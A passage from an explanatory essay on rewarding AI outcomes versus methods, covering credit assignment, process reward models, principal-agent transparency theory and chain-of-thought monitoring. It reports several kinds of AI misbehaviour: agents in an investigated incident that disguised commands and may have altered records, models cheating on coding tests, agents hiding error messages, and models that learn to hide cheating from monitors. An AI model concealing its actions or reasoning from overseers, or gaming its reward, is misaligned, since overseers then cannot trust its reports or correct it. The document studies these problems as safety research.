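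Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take one person more than 30 working years.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits, or about $300 per transcript. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators found hard to check. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. METR believes a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, which suggests the main obstacle was the cost of reading.

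The investigators could use the records to reconstruct the main events, how the agents had worked together, and the reasons the agents had written down for their actions. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts and estimated that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

The investigators could not rule out that agents had altered or deleted some of the records. Over 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had deliberately disguised, although the cases they found were small and obvious. They also could not rule out that their AI assistants had misled them, since they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident.

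The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases so that they can study such questions thoroughly.

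## Whether outcomes can supply the missing judgement of each step

Judging every step of a trajectory takes time and expertise, but judging the result is often easy. A designer who knows which of many recorded trajectories succeeded may be able to work out which steps were good without asking anyone. Researchers call the problem of working this out from results the *credit assignment problem*.

In theory, outcomes can be almost as informative as a reward for every step, or they can provide almost no information about the early steps of a long task. How informative they are depends mainly on how often the same situations recur and how long the effects of a mistake last.

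### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a designer who has n recorded trajectories of H steps each. She knows the total reward of each trajectory but not what each step contributed. They assume that the total is the sum of the step rewards, r(s_1, a_1) + … + r(s_H, a_H), where s_h is the state and a_h the action at step h. The designer can then use regression to pick the reward function that minimizes the sum of squared differences between its totals and the recorded ones.

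Suppose an agent chooses A or B and then, from the same state either way, chooses X or Y. The records show these totals.

| | Then X | Then Y |
|---|---|---|
| **First A** | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| **First B** | 0.5 | Never tried |

After A, choosing Y instead of X lowers the trajectory's value by 0.3. If rewards add up, it must lower it by the same amount after B, so B followed by Y is worth 0.2. The designer can value a trajectory she has never seen because she has seen each of its steps in other trajectories.

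She still doesn't know what each step is worth by itself. A and X could be worth 0.4 and 0.3, or 0.3 and 0.4, if B and Y shift to match. This doesn't matter for choosing a policy, because every total stays the same.

Jia and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, her estimate of any policy's average total reward is wrong by at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n).

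Here |R| is the number of reward functions she considers, one of which must be the true one. C measures *coverage*, or how well the recorded data represent the policy she wants to evaluate. To calculate C, she divides how often the policy takes each action in each state by how often the data contain that action in that state, and takes the largest ratio. If the policy always takes an action that the data contain half the time, C is 2.

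Halving the error requires four times as many trajectories. If coverage stays the same, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many trajectories, so the requirement doesn't grow exponentially. Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from totals is no harder than learning from step rewards, apart from factors like these. Their proof covers a fixed set of recorded data, not training that keeps producing new trajectories.

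But coverage can itself grow exponentially with the number of choices. Suppose an agent makes 20 choices between two actions, and the data come from choosing at random. If earlier choices don't affect the state, C is 2 for a policy that makes a fixed choice at each step. If every history leads to a different state, only about one recorded trajectory in a million matches all 20 of that policy's choices. C is then about a million, and the bound requires roughly 500,000 times as many trajectories as in the first case.

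Language models are in the second situation if the state is all the text so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps then essentially reduces to coverage of whole trajectories. The designer could treat two texts as the same state when they establish the same facts, but she would need a way to tell when they do.

The rule above also depends heavily on the assumption that rewards add up. Suppose the task succeeds only if the agent takes both of the right steps, A and X. A then X scores 1, while A then Y and B then X each score 0. The rule would now give B then Y a score of −1, although its true score is 0.

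The rewards would add up again if the second state included whether the first step was right and the whole reward came at the end. But the first step's reward would then always be zero, so recovering it wouldn't tell the designer whether the agent had made a mistake, even if the designer had a good estimate of how well the policy performs.

### Replaying the task from each step

A designer who can restart the agent from any recorded state can estimate its chance of success from there more directly, by letting it finish the task many times. She might then reward each step by the chance of success after it (its Q-value) or by the change in that chance (its advantage).

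Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage is a safe choice, because the policy that earns the most of it also performs best on the task. Using the Q-value instead can lead to a worse policy. Suppose the agent can take an easy route, which succeeds 90% of the time, or a hard one, which succeeds exactly when its second step is right. The policy used for the replays picks each route half the time and gets the second step of the hard route right half the time, so it succeeds 70% of the time.

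| Route | True chance of success | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 |
| Hard, with the right second step | 1 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 |

Q-values favour the easy route because they count its good prospects twice. The advantages add up to the true chance of success minus 0.7, so they rank the routes correctly.

Replays measure how useful a step is to a particular policy, not whether the step is correct. If the policy usually notices and fixes an arithmetic slip, the slip will barely lower its chance of success. In the example, choosing the hard route has a negative advantage even though it is the first step of the best solution. This doesn't prevent a designer from finding a good policy, but the designer can't tell from success rates alone whether an argument is valid.

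### How evidence about early steps fades

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) studies a learner that has a record of every state and of whether each trajectory succeeded, but no labels for which steps were valid. The argument applies to factories as well as to AI. When a finished computer chip fails its test, the manufacturer wants to know which of many production stages caused the fault.

Suppose a solution is either sound or unsound after each step. At every later step, a sound solution has a 4% chance of going wrong and an unsound one has a 4% chance of recovering. The gap between their chances of success then shrinks by 8% with each step. After 50 steps, a solution that began sound is only about 1.5 percentage points more likely to succeed than one that began unsound, and detecting that difference would take thousands of trajectories.

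The number of trajectories needed depends on the square of the difference, so the strength of the evidence falls by a factor of 0.92², or about 0.85, per step. Emadi calls this factor η. In the general model, Δ² measures how much a good step and a bad one differ in the states they lead to, immediately afterwards. After d more steps, the difference visible in the outcome is at most η^d · Δ². Telling the two cases apart takes about 1/(η^d · Δ²) trajectories, so with n trajectories the furthest she can look back is given by

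n · η^d · Δ² = 1, or d = ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η).

Emadi calls this distance the *critical horizon*. The full formula also includes a small term for how reliable the test has to be. For a chip factory with 50 stages, 10,000 test wafers and Δ² = 0.2, nΔ² is 2,000 and its logarithm is 7.60.

| η | ln(1/η) | Critical horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.163 | 47 steps |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 72 steps |

If η is 0.85, final tests can't reliably reveal a fault in the first few stages. Doubling the number of wafers would extend the horizon by only about four steps. If η is 0.90, every stage is within the horizon, and Emadi concludes that final tests are enough. But the formula is a limit on what any such test can do, so a stage must be within the horizon for final tests to reveal its faults reliably, and even that may not be sufficient.

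An intermediate check helps because fewer steps weaken the evidence before it is tested. When η is 0.85, detecting a fault at the start takes about 17,000 trajectories if the only check comes 50 steps later, but about 290 if there is also one halfway through. If every step weakens the evidence equally, evenly spaced checks are best, and their number has to grow almost in proportion to the length of the task to keep the amount of data needed manageable.

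Someone has to be able to judge the half-finished work, though. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a program to check each step against the declared types of its inputs and outputs. This needs no human labels, but checking that a step returned a date doesn't by itself show that the date is correct.

Emadi also argues that generating several continuations from the same point adds less information than it seems to, because their results are correlated. At a correlation of 0.2, even 500 continuations provide no more information than five independent ones. This limits how well the designer can estimate a policy's general quality. But continuations from one recorded step are correlated largely because they share that step and everything before it. If she wants to estimate the chance of success from exactly that point, and samples each continuation independently, more of them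 will keep improving her estimate.

### What separates the two results

| | Jia and colleagues | Emadi |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about a step | Recorded steps and total rewards | Outcomes |
| Coverage | Bounded | Gets exponentially worse with length |
| Effect of steps on the result | Their rewards add up | One mistake may ruin everything |
| Aim | To evaluate and improve a policy | To tell whether a given step was good |

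The critical horizon applies to tests that use only the outcomes, but Emadi's learner has the full record, which makes a large difference in the example with sound and unsound solutions. Suppose the designer could sort the recorded states into two groups without knowing which group was sound. With 10,000 trajectories split fairly evenly between the groups, she could estimate how often solutions move between them at each step. She could then use the outcomes to find out which group does better at the end, and work backwards from there. If the groups capture everything that matters for later steps, she could estimate the gap of 1.5 points to within a few per cent of its size.

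She would not need step labels, but she would need to recognise when two differently worded solutions are in the same position. She needs the same ability to get good coverage in Jia and colleagues' theorem, so both results depend on how well she can interpret the record.

How mistakes combine matters for method rewards too. If a solution has 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, then 99 steps are right on average, but the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A reward that adds up correct steps can therefore favour the wrong policy. A policy that makes exactly one fatal mistake in every solution would score 99, while a policy that gets every step right nine times out of ten and every step wrong otherwise would average 90, even though only the second ever reaches a correct solution.

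Emadi looked at 50 solutions that a language model wrote to grade-school mathematics problems. In 16% of them, at least four fifths of the steps were right but the answer was wrong. An alternative to adding the steps' scores is to multiply them, as *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) does with each step's estimated probability of being correct. In training, however, multiplying gives a policy with many mistakes left to fix little reward for fixing one. At 95% accuracy over 100 steps, the learning signal is 0.6% as strong as with a sum. Emadi suggests starting with the sum and gradually moving towards the product.

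Fatal mistakes can make credit assignment easier. If a mistake in the first step always ruins the solution and the other 99 steps are each 99% reliable, a good first step leads to success 37% of the time and a bad one never does. A few dozen trajectories would be enough to tell the two apart. If the later steps are only 90% reliable, a good first step leads to success about once in 34,000 attempts, so almost every trajectory fails whether the first step was good or bad. Outcomes are therefore much more informative when the policy is already fairly reliable.

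Emadi's numerical tests mostly use artificial processes that fit the model's assumptions, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show how fast evidence fades in real reasoning. Emadi also cites outside research consistent with such fading, in which networks trained to predict success gave nearly constant predictions for the early steps of long reasoning chains.

### Right answers reached by wrong steps

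Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which happens to be correct, so an outcome reward counts it as a success. The same method turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2, so it would receive less reward over many problems. But a policy may learn many other bad steps that give correct answers more often.

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues measured how common such successes were, using a 70-billion-parameter model. Some versions were trained to imitate solutions written by people, while others started from five examples and were trained on whether their final answers were right. They also trained reward models to choose the best of 96 solutions or to guide further training. An outcome-trained reward model predicted after every line whether the final answer would be right, while a step-trained one learned from people's labels of the steps.

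| Policy learned from | Solution chosen by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Outcome-trained reward model | The same kind of model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
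| Imitation | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two rows show almost the same number of wrong answers but very different reasoning. If every solution with a wrong answer also contained a wrong step, about two in five of the flawed solutions in the first row still reached the right answer. The share is about one in five if we count only faults that both human raters found.

The outcome-trained reward model removed most of these errors without any step labels. Its scores agreed more closely with people's judgements of the steps than with the outcomes it was trained to predict, which suggests that detecting a bad step was easier for the model than predicting the final answer. The step-trained reward model did slightly better, but the gap of 0.9 percentage points in the last column is well within the disagreement between raters.

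Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their problems. The labelled solutions averaged only about six steps, so evidence about the early steps had little chance to weaken. The step-trained model also started from the outcome-trained one and then learned from relatively few labelled solutions, so its results don't show what step labels can do alone.

### Harder problems and tools

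Step labels made a clearer difference in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which used the harder problems of the MATH benchmark. People assigned about 800,000 labels, marking each step as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. A reward model trained on these labels picked correct solutions for 78% of a representative set of test problems, significantly more than one trained on outcomes.

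The two reward models learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues sent the labellers convincing solutions with wrong answers, which are especially informative. The outcome-trained model learned from 100 ordinary samples per problem. This set was about ten times as large as the labelled one and didn't overlap with it. Some of the difference in the models' performance may therefore come from the choice of solutions. Lightman and colleagues also kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed, so their result is about choosing among finished solutions, not training a policy.

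Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *ToolComp*, using tasks that require a model to combine tools such as web search and a calculator. Step-trained reward models were better than outcome-trained ones at ranking a correct trajectory first, by 19% for trajectories from a base model and 11% for those from a fine-tuned one. A language model supplied the step labels for training, which makes them cheaper, but they are useful only if that model can tell whether a search or calculation was sensible.

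### Why DeepSeek rewarded results

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 reasoning model without a process reward model, relying largely on automatic checks of final answers. In their 2025 paper, its researchers list process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts and give three reasons. A single step in general reasoning is hard to define. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. A policy will also exploit a learned reward model, and retraining that model takes more computing power and complicates the process. The researchers found such models useful for choosing among finished solutions but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training.

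Only the difficulty of judging a step is itself a problem of evaluation, and it is worse outside mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research on process reward models still focuses on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct. When a model looks up documents as it reasons, a judge also has to check whether the documents support what it wrote. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent was correct, so researchers have to estimate this from eventual outcomes.

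Policies can still exploit the reward even if the labels are good. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that they can exploit a process reward model, much as Wang's policies exploited their judges. An automatic check of the final answer gives policies fewer mistakes to exploit.

R1 shows that a designer can train a strong reasoning model without labelling its steps, but it doesn't show that the model's steps are right whenever its answers are.

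### Learning to judge steps from outcomes

Later researchers have trained judges, rather than policies, on outcomes alone. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave a language model problems with proposed solutions. The model wrote out its assessment, labelled each step as valid or invalid, and then gave a verdict on whether the whole solution was correct. The reward was 1 if this verdict was right and 0 otherwise. The step labels didn't affect the reward, but training reinforced the entire response, including the assessment and the labels.

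The idea is that a judge that checks the steps properly will usually reach a better verdict. Fan and colleagues tested this on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which the judge must find the first mistake or recognise that there is none. The scores below are out of 100, for judges built on the same 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.8 |
| Step labels estimated by replaying from each step | 61.7 |
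| Step scores inferred from 197,000 outcomes, without a written assessment | 41.5 |
| Written assessment, rewarded on 3,200 outcomes | 77.7 |

A variant of the model that reasons longer improved from 60.3 to 85.2. GPT-5.4 scored 79.4 without special training. A reward model trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels scored 56.5, but it used an older base model, so the comparison is weak evidence of how useful human labels are.

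The inferred scores in the third row come from a method, also described in *BioPRM* (2026), that derives a reward for each step from outcome labels alone if the reward has a particular mathematical form. Scoring every step didn't ensure that the scores located the mistakes. The written assessment was essential, since training improved the model's step judgements by only 0.7 points when Fan and colleagues asked it for labels without one.

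A set of 3,200 right-or-wrong labels is far too small to teach a model mathematics, so the model must already have had considerable ability to recognise valid reasoning. Training probably made it apply that ability more consistently, which would explain why the results depended on the starting model. One older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly became better at judging outcomes, but its step judgements improved only briefly and then got worse. It seems to have learned to detect wrong solutions without locating the errors.

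Fan and colleagues give a theoretical account of when the method should work. They show that the information a judge's assessment contains about the steps is at least

(uncertainty about the outcome at first glance) − (uncertainty due to the judge's errors) − (uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if all the step labels were known).

Suppose half of all solutions are correct and the judge can't tell which at first glance, so the first term is 1 bit. If the judge's final verdict is wrong 10% of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits. In mathematics the step labels may fully determine the outcome, which makes the third term zero. The assessment must then contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. But knowing only whether a solution contains a mistake would provide that much, so the bound doesn't show that the judge can find the mistake.

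In other tasks the bound can be uninformative. If someone who knew all the step labels would still misjudge the outcome one time in five, the third term would be 0.72 bits and the bound would fall below zero. Such misjudgements can happen when an agent takes only reasonable steps but fails because it left out a necessary one. On a benchmark of agent trajectories, the same training improved the judges' average accuracy at finding the first mistake by only 2.5 to 5.4 points, and no judge exceeded 50%.

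Better step judgements also made little difference to the choice of final answers. Fan and colleagues had judges pick one of eight solutions to each mathematics problem. The model whose ProcessBench score had risen by 25 points picked a correct solution 73.3% of the time, up from 72.8% before training. Better step judgements would therefore help little if a designer cares only about the answer, but they might help a lot if the designer wants a valid argument.

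### When the outcome label is wrong

All of these methods need someone or something to judge the outcome. Jia and colleagues assume the recorded totals are the true ones, and Emadi assumes a final inspection. Uesato and colleagues used problems whose answers are whole numbers that a program can compare, and Fan and colleagues trained on solutions already labelled right or wrong. If nobody can judge the result of a research plan, for example, these methods cannot be used to judge its steps.

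Random errors in the outcome labels are manageable. If 10% of the labels are wrong regardless of what the agent did, every measured difference in success rates shrinks to 80% of its true size, and the designer needs about 1.6 times as many trajectories to detect the difference.

More data won't correct a systematic error in how outcomes are scored. In Lang and colleagues' example, the human evaluator overrated an agent that hid error messages. If a designer repeatedly replayed the task from the point where the agent decides whether to hide errors, she would find that hiding them raises the average score. She would have correctly credited that step for the higher score, but training on that credit would teach the agent to hide its failures.

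## Whether seeing more helps a principal who judges poorly

Buyers in the credence-goods experiment gained almost nothing from seeing which service they got, but it didn't hurt them much either. Holmström's theorem implies that extra information should never hurt a principal, because she can leave useless information out of the pay rule. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, found a case in which seeing what the agent does makes the principal worse off. The agent is an expert who wants her to think well of him.

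### The expert who ignores his own judgement

Prat's abstract example fits a doctor whose patient is equally likely to have disease A or disease B. Each disease has its own treatment, and the patient recovers only if the doctor picks the right one. Half of all doctors are good. A good doctor's examination always points to A when the disease is A, but is a coin toss when the disease is B. A bad doctor's examination is a coin toss in both cases. Neither the patient nor the doctor knows whether the doctor is good.

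The doctor has no preference between the two treatments, and both take the same effort. He wants the patient to believe that he is good. In the longer version in Prat's 2002 working paper, he wants this because the principal (here, the patient) will later decide whether to keep the agent or replace him with another drawn at random.

Eight typical cases look like this.

| | Examination points to A | Examination points to B |
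|---|---|---|
| Good doctor, disease A | 2 | 0 |
| Bad doctor, disease A | 1 | 1 |
| Good doctor, disease B | 1 | 1 |
| Bad doctor, disease B | 1 | 1 |

The examination is right in five of the eight cases, so a patient whose doctor follows it recovers with probability 5/8.

Suppose first that she sees only whether she recovers. Good doctors account for three of the five recoveries, so a recovery raises her belief that her doctor is good from 1/2 to 3/5. They account for one of the three failures, so a failure lowers that belief to 1/3. (Prat gives 2/5 for a failure, which doesn't fit the other numbers, but the argument works with either.) The doctor impresses her most by curing her, so he acts on what his examination shows.

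Now suppose she can also see the treatment. From the treatment and the result, she can work out which disease she had. If doctors follow their examinations, she should believe the following.

| Treatment | Disease | Chance that the doctor is good |
|---|---|---|
| For A | A | 2/3 |
| For A | B | 1/2 |
| For B | A | 0 |
| For B | B | 1/2 |

Treating for B can't improve the doctor's reputation, because good and bad doctors recognise B equally often. If the disease was A, treating for B shows that he is a bad doctor, because a good doctor never misses A. When his examination points to B, the disease is B with probability 2/3. If he treats for B, the patient's belief that he is good will average 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3. If he treats for A, it will average 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 5/9. He therefore treats for A, although he expects the treatment to fail.

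The patient can work this out too, so she can no longer hold the beliefs in the table. Prat proves that no equilibrium exists in which the treatment depends on the examination. At best, the doctor gives every patient the same treatment. The patient's chance of recovery then falls from 5/8 to 1/2, and she learns nothing that helps her decide whether to keep him.

The trouble comes from how unevenly ability shows. Let g_A be how much more often a good doctor recognises A than a bad one does, and g_B the same for B. Let m_A and m_B be how often an average doctor's examination points to A when the disease is A and when it is B. If the diseases are equally likely and g_A is the larger gap, doctors can stay honest in front of a watching patient only if

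g_B / g_A ≥ m_B / m_A.

In the example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 2/3. If good doctors also recognised B three times out of four, both sides would be 1/2 and the doctor would be barely willing to stay honest. Seeing the treatment would then only help the patient, because the doctor would behave as before and the patient would learn more about him.

Prat notes that when a doctor's ability shows mainly in one disease, the treatment reveals the most about him, but the patient would also do better to promise not to look at it. Once he has treated her, she has every reason to break that promise.

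### Why Holmström's theorem still holds

Holmström's principal chooses a pay rule before the agent acts and then sticks to it, so she can promise to ignore any signal that would distort the agent's behaviour. Prat's principal rewards the agent with her opinion of him, which she can't help changing when she sees new evidence. Prat gets his result by assuming that the principal and agent can't sign long-term contracts based on what they observe.

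If the patient could pay the doctor a bonus for recovery, the problem would go away. When the examination points to B, treating for A raises the doctor's expected reputation by 5/9 − 1/3 = 2/9 but lowers the chance of a cure by 1/3. The bonus therefore keeps the doctor honest if it is worth at least 2/3 to him, on a scale where 1 is the difference between being thought certainly bad and certainly good. The patient could then safely watch the treatment.

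The two agents also misbehave in different ways. Holmström's agent avoids effort, while Prat's makes no choice about effort and instead fails to use what he knows. Bar-Isaac's *Transparency, Career Concerns, and Incentives for Acquiring Expertise* studies an agent whose knowledge depends partly on effort. Observing his choice of project still pushes him towards certain kinds. But if success in those projects depends heavily on being well informed, he has more reason to gather information, so being observed can make him a better expert.

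### Seeing actions and seeing results

Fear of failure keeps Prat's expert honest, but only if the principal finds out about failures. Prat therefore concludes that seeing actions and seeing results are complements. The more often the principal sees results, the more often she can see actions without making the expert conform.

Suppose the patient sometimes sees the treatment and, independently, sometimes learns whether it worked. If she always learns the result, the doctor stays honest as long as she sees the treatment in at most 2/7 of cases, or 29%. If she learns the result half the time, the limit falls to 2/13, or 15%. If she never learns it, any chance that she will see the treatment makes him conform.

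Prat gives the example of a health reform. The public can read its provisions at once, but its effects take years to appear. Freedom-of-information laws fit this pattern. Sweden, for instance, doesn't let citizens see the working papers behind a decision until the government has put it into effect. Prat also cites a comparison of American pension funds and mutual funds by Lakonishok and colleagues. Pension-fund clients question managers about strategy, while mutual-fund investors mostly look at yearly returns. The pension funds did worse, as the theory predicts, but close monitoring is only one of the explanations that Lakonishok and colleagues considered.

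*Costly transparency* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2012) showed that seeing results can also do harm when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance of a flood. An unnecessary evacuation does 1 unit of harm, and failing to evacuate before a flood does 10. The expected harm is 0.8 from evacuating and 2 from staying, so the public would want to evacuate. But staying will look right four times out of five. If the public will later see whether a flood came, an official who wants to look competent may decide not to evacuate.

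Fox and Van Weelden also consider situations in which one state of the world is known beforehand to be much likelier than the other. If seeing the results helps the principal there, seeing them without the action helps her more. She does best when she sees either the action or the results, but not both. This is compatible with Prat's finding, since seeing results can make it safer to see actions but still not safe enough to be worthwhile.

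### Paying for agreement

An employer who can't observe a result may have to compare a worker's report with her own opinion. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studies what happens when the worker's pay depends on that comparison. The worker can put effort into finding something out, the employer has some information of her own, and the worker has some idea of what she thinks. Two people who have both looked into a question tend to reach the same answer, so she can treat agreement as a sign that he did the work. But if she pays for agreement, he shifts his report towards what he believes she thinks.

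In a simplified example, a manager wants to know whether a new product will sell, and the odds are even. Her own hunch is right 60% of the time, while her worker could do research that is right 80% of the time. The worker wants his report to agree with her hunch. If he knew nothing about it, his best choice would be to do the research and report the result. If he instead hears a rumour about her hunch that is accurate 70% of the time, the rumour matches her hunch in 65% of the cases where it conflicts with his research. He therefore always reports the rumour and needn't do the research. His report is then right 54% of the time, which is less often than her own hunch.

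The worker would report what his research found if the manager's hunch were right more than 83% of the time, because the research would then predict her hunch better than the rumour does. But at that level of accuracy, she would be a better judge of the product than he is.

She could instead pay a flat wage, which gives him no reason to lie but also no reason to do the research. Prendergast shows that firms may prefer this to keep workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can get both effort and honesty.

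The example allows a scheme with this effect. The manager asks the worker for both the research and the rumour, uses them to calculate how likely each possible hunch is, and pays the worker according to how accurate that forecast is. With a suitable scoring formula, the worker does best by reporting both truthfully. But to design the scheme, the manager has to know how reliable the research and the rumour are, and that the worker heard a rumour at all.

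### Explaining oneself to non-experts

*Transparency is Surveillance* (Nguyen, 2022) builds a philosophical argument on a worry that Onora O'Neill raised in 2002 about experts who answer to the public. Experts often have reasons that outsiders can't follow, so if they must explain themselves in public, they will invent reasons that sound acceptable. In O'Neill's version, they still act as they would have anyway. Nguyen thinks the demand for explanations can also change what they do. Experts who can't or won't invent a reason may stick to actions that a non-expert would find justified, and so lose much of the benefit of their expertise.

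Charity Navigator, for example, rates charities for donors, and for years it rated them mainly on how little they spent on staff and running costs. This seemed sensible to donors, including Nguyen, who used the ratings. But charities competed for donations by cutting these costs, and some could no longer hire the people they needed. Nguyen also had to report on student outcomes for a philosophy department. The professors wanted students to become more curious and intellectually humble, while state legislators often wanted to see graduation rates and incomes.

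Nguyen would keep some transparency, because the private judgement that it restricts can hide bias and corruption as well as skill. Monitoring is most justified when the people being watched are likely to be corrupt and their overseers are careful and well-intentioned, and it does most damage when skilled, honest people answer to overseers who don't understand their work. Opening the records to other experts intrudes less than opening them to everyone. The evidence comes from case studies that Nguyen chose to show the harm at its starkest, so we can't use it to estimate how often the harm outweighs the benefit.

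### A policy without a reputation

If a policy's reward depends on how its trajectory looks to an overseer, training will strengthen whatever behaviour she approves of. This holds even though the policy has no reputation or public to consider, and even if it has no information about her.

Suppose a designer trains a diagnostic policy using the patient's beliefs in the second table above as the reward. A policy that follows the examination receives an average reward of 0.50 and cures 62.5% of patients, while one that treats everyone for A receives 0.58 and cures 50%. Prat's patient would notice the change and stop being impressed, but a fixed reward would continue to favour treating everyone for A.

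Something similar could happen in the other two cases. A policy can learn as much about an overseer's opinions from thousands of past rewards as the worker learned from the rumour. If an overseer gives low marks to correct arguments that she can't follow, the policy will learn to avoid them, as Nguyen's experts do.

The designer can write a reward that depends only on the result, and the training algorithm will apply it no matter what she reads afterwards. Like Holmström's principal, she can commit in advance, so she can study the whole trajectory without changing what the policy learns. Prat's patient can't commit in this way because her opinion is the doctor's reward, and it changes as soon as she sees the treatment.

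Holmström's theorem assumes that the principal makes the best possible use of a signal. A designer who misjudges what the signal means may do better to leave it out, so the theorem doesn't show that putting the trajectory into the reward is safe.

### Reading the record without rewarding it

A designer can read a model's chain of thought to find out what happened, or she can let it affect the reward. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, explains why reading it without letting it affect the reward is valuable. Training often penalises a model for showing an intention to misbehave in its output. If the reward doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, the intention may still be visible there. An overseer who sees it can block the action, substitute a safer one or investigate further.

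*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper by Bowen Baker and others at OpenAI, found that seeing a model's reasoning helps a monitor catch cheating even when the monitor is weaker than the model. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, monitored the company's most advanced model of the time on programming tasks. It caught cheating much better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs. But the paper also found that penalising a model for suspect reasoning can remove the evidence of cheating without stopping the cheating itself.

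On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published initial guidelines for reinforcement learning on frontier models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, using live monitoring that can pause a training run, and keeping agents' transcripts in tamper-proof storage. Developers who followed this advice would keep a fuller record than before while basing less of the reward on it. The guidelines cover only training, and OpenAI expects to revise them.

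It isn't always obvious which use a designer is making of the record. Suppose 10 of 100 solutions cheat by exploiting a weak test, and the reasoning reveals this in five of them. If the designer reads the reasoning and throws out those five, the other five still earn the full reward, so training now favours cheating that the reasoning doesn't reveal. If she instead uses those five to find the weakness and repair the test, all ten lose the reward, whether or not their reasoning reveals the cheating. Training several models and keeping the one whose reasoning looks cleanest would be a milder form of the first mistake.

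Companies have also broken the rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic didn't notice it for a long time. OpenAI built a system to detect such mistakes automatically, scanned its earlier training runs, and found that graders had seen the reasoning in parts of them.

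It is uncertain how much damage this did. OpenAI found no clear sign that the reasoning had changed the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) mostly accepts OpenAI's conclusion that a substantial effect is unlikely. The reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have raised about releasing the models.

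The remaining concern is that some effects may be too small or too specific for these tests to detect. In one scenario, the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the trajectories that the affected grader scored, and the grader marks down only those. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that grader scored 1.5% of trajectories, so the scenario involves about 15 trajectories in a million. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Frontier training is so large that even this tiny share might teach the model to stop mentioning such goals without changing its monitorability score.

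The reviewer estimated a very roughly 3% chance that the accident had suppressed admissions of this kind. Even if it had, the chain of thought would probably reveal any attempt by the model to do something harmful. But the suppression would have removed early evidence that something was wrong with the model's goals.

Keeping the reasoning away from graders may also not be enough. The reviewer notes that rewarding outputs can change the chain of thought too, and that companies train new models partly on text from older ones, which could pass on any habit of concealment. They think either effect could plausibly matter more than accidental grading of the reasoning, and warn against focusing too much on preventing that grading.

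OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* is more reassuring. It found that reinforcement learning at the scale then used for frontier models didn't appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. But that research came before Astra. OpenAI found Astra's chain of thought less revealing than its predecessor's, though something other than the reward could have caused the decline. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes checking monitorability during training as well as before release, which could reveal a decline early enough to respond.

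A designer can also get more readable reasoning without rewarding readability. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. However, this takes more computation each time someone uses the model.

A designer who keeps all reasoning out of the reward also gives up step labels, because a process reward model for mathematics has to read the solution it scores. The risk of including reasoning in the reward probably depends on what the grader marks down. A grader that scores the general quality of the reasoning may well penalise an admission of cheating, but one that checks only whether each line of algebra follows from the last is unlikely to do so.

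## When it pays to reward the method

A designer can usually guess better than chance which methods are good. Whether she should base the reward on that guess depends on how accurate it is and how much it would cost to measure results instead.

### How accurate the judge must be

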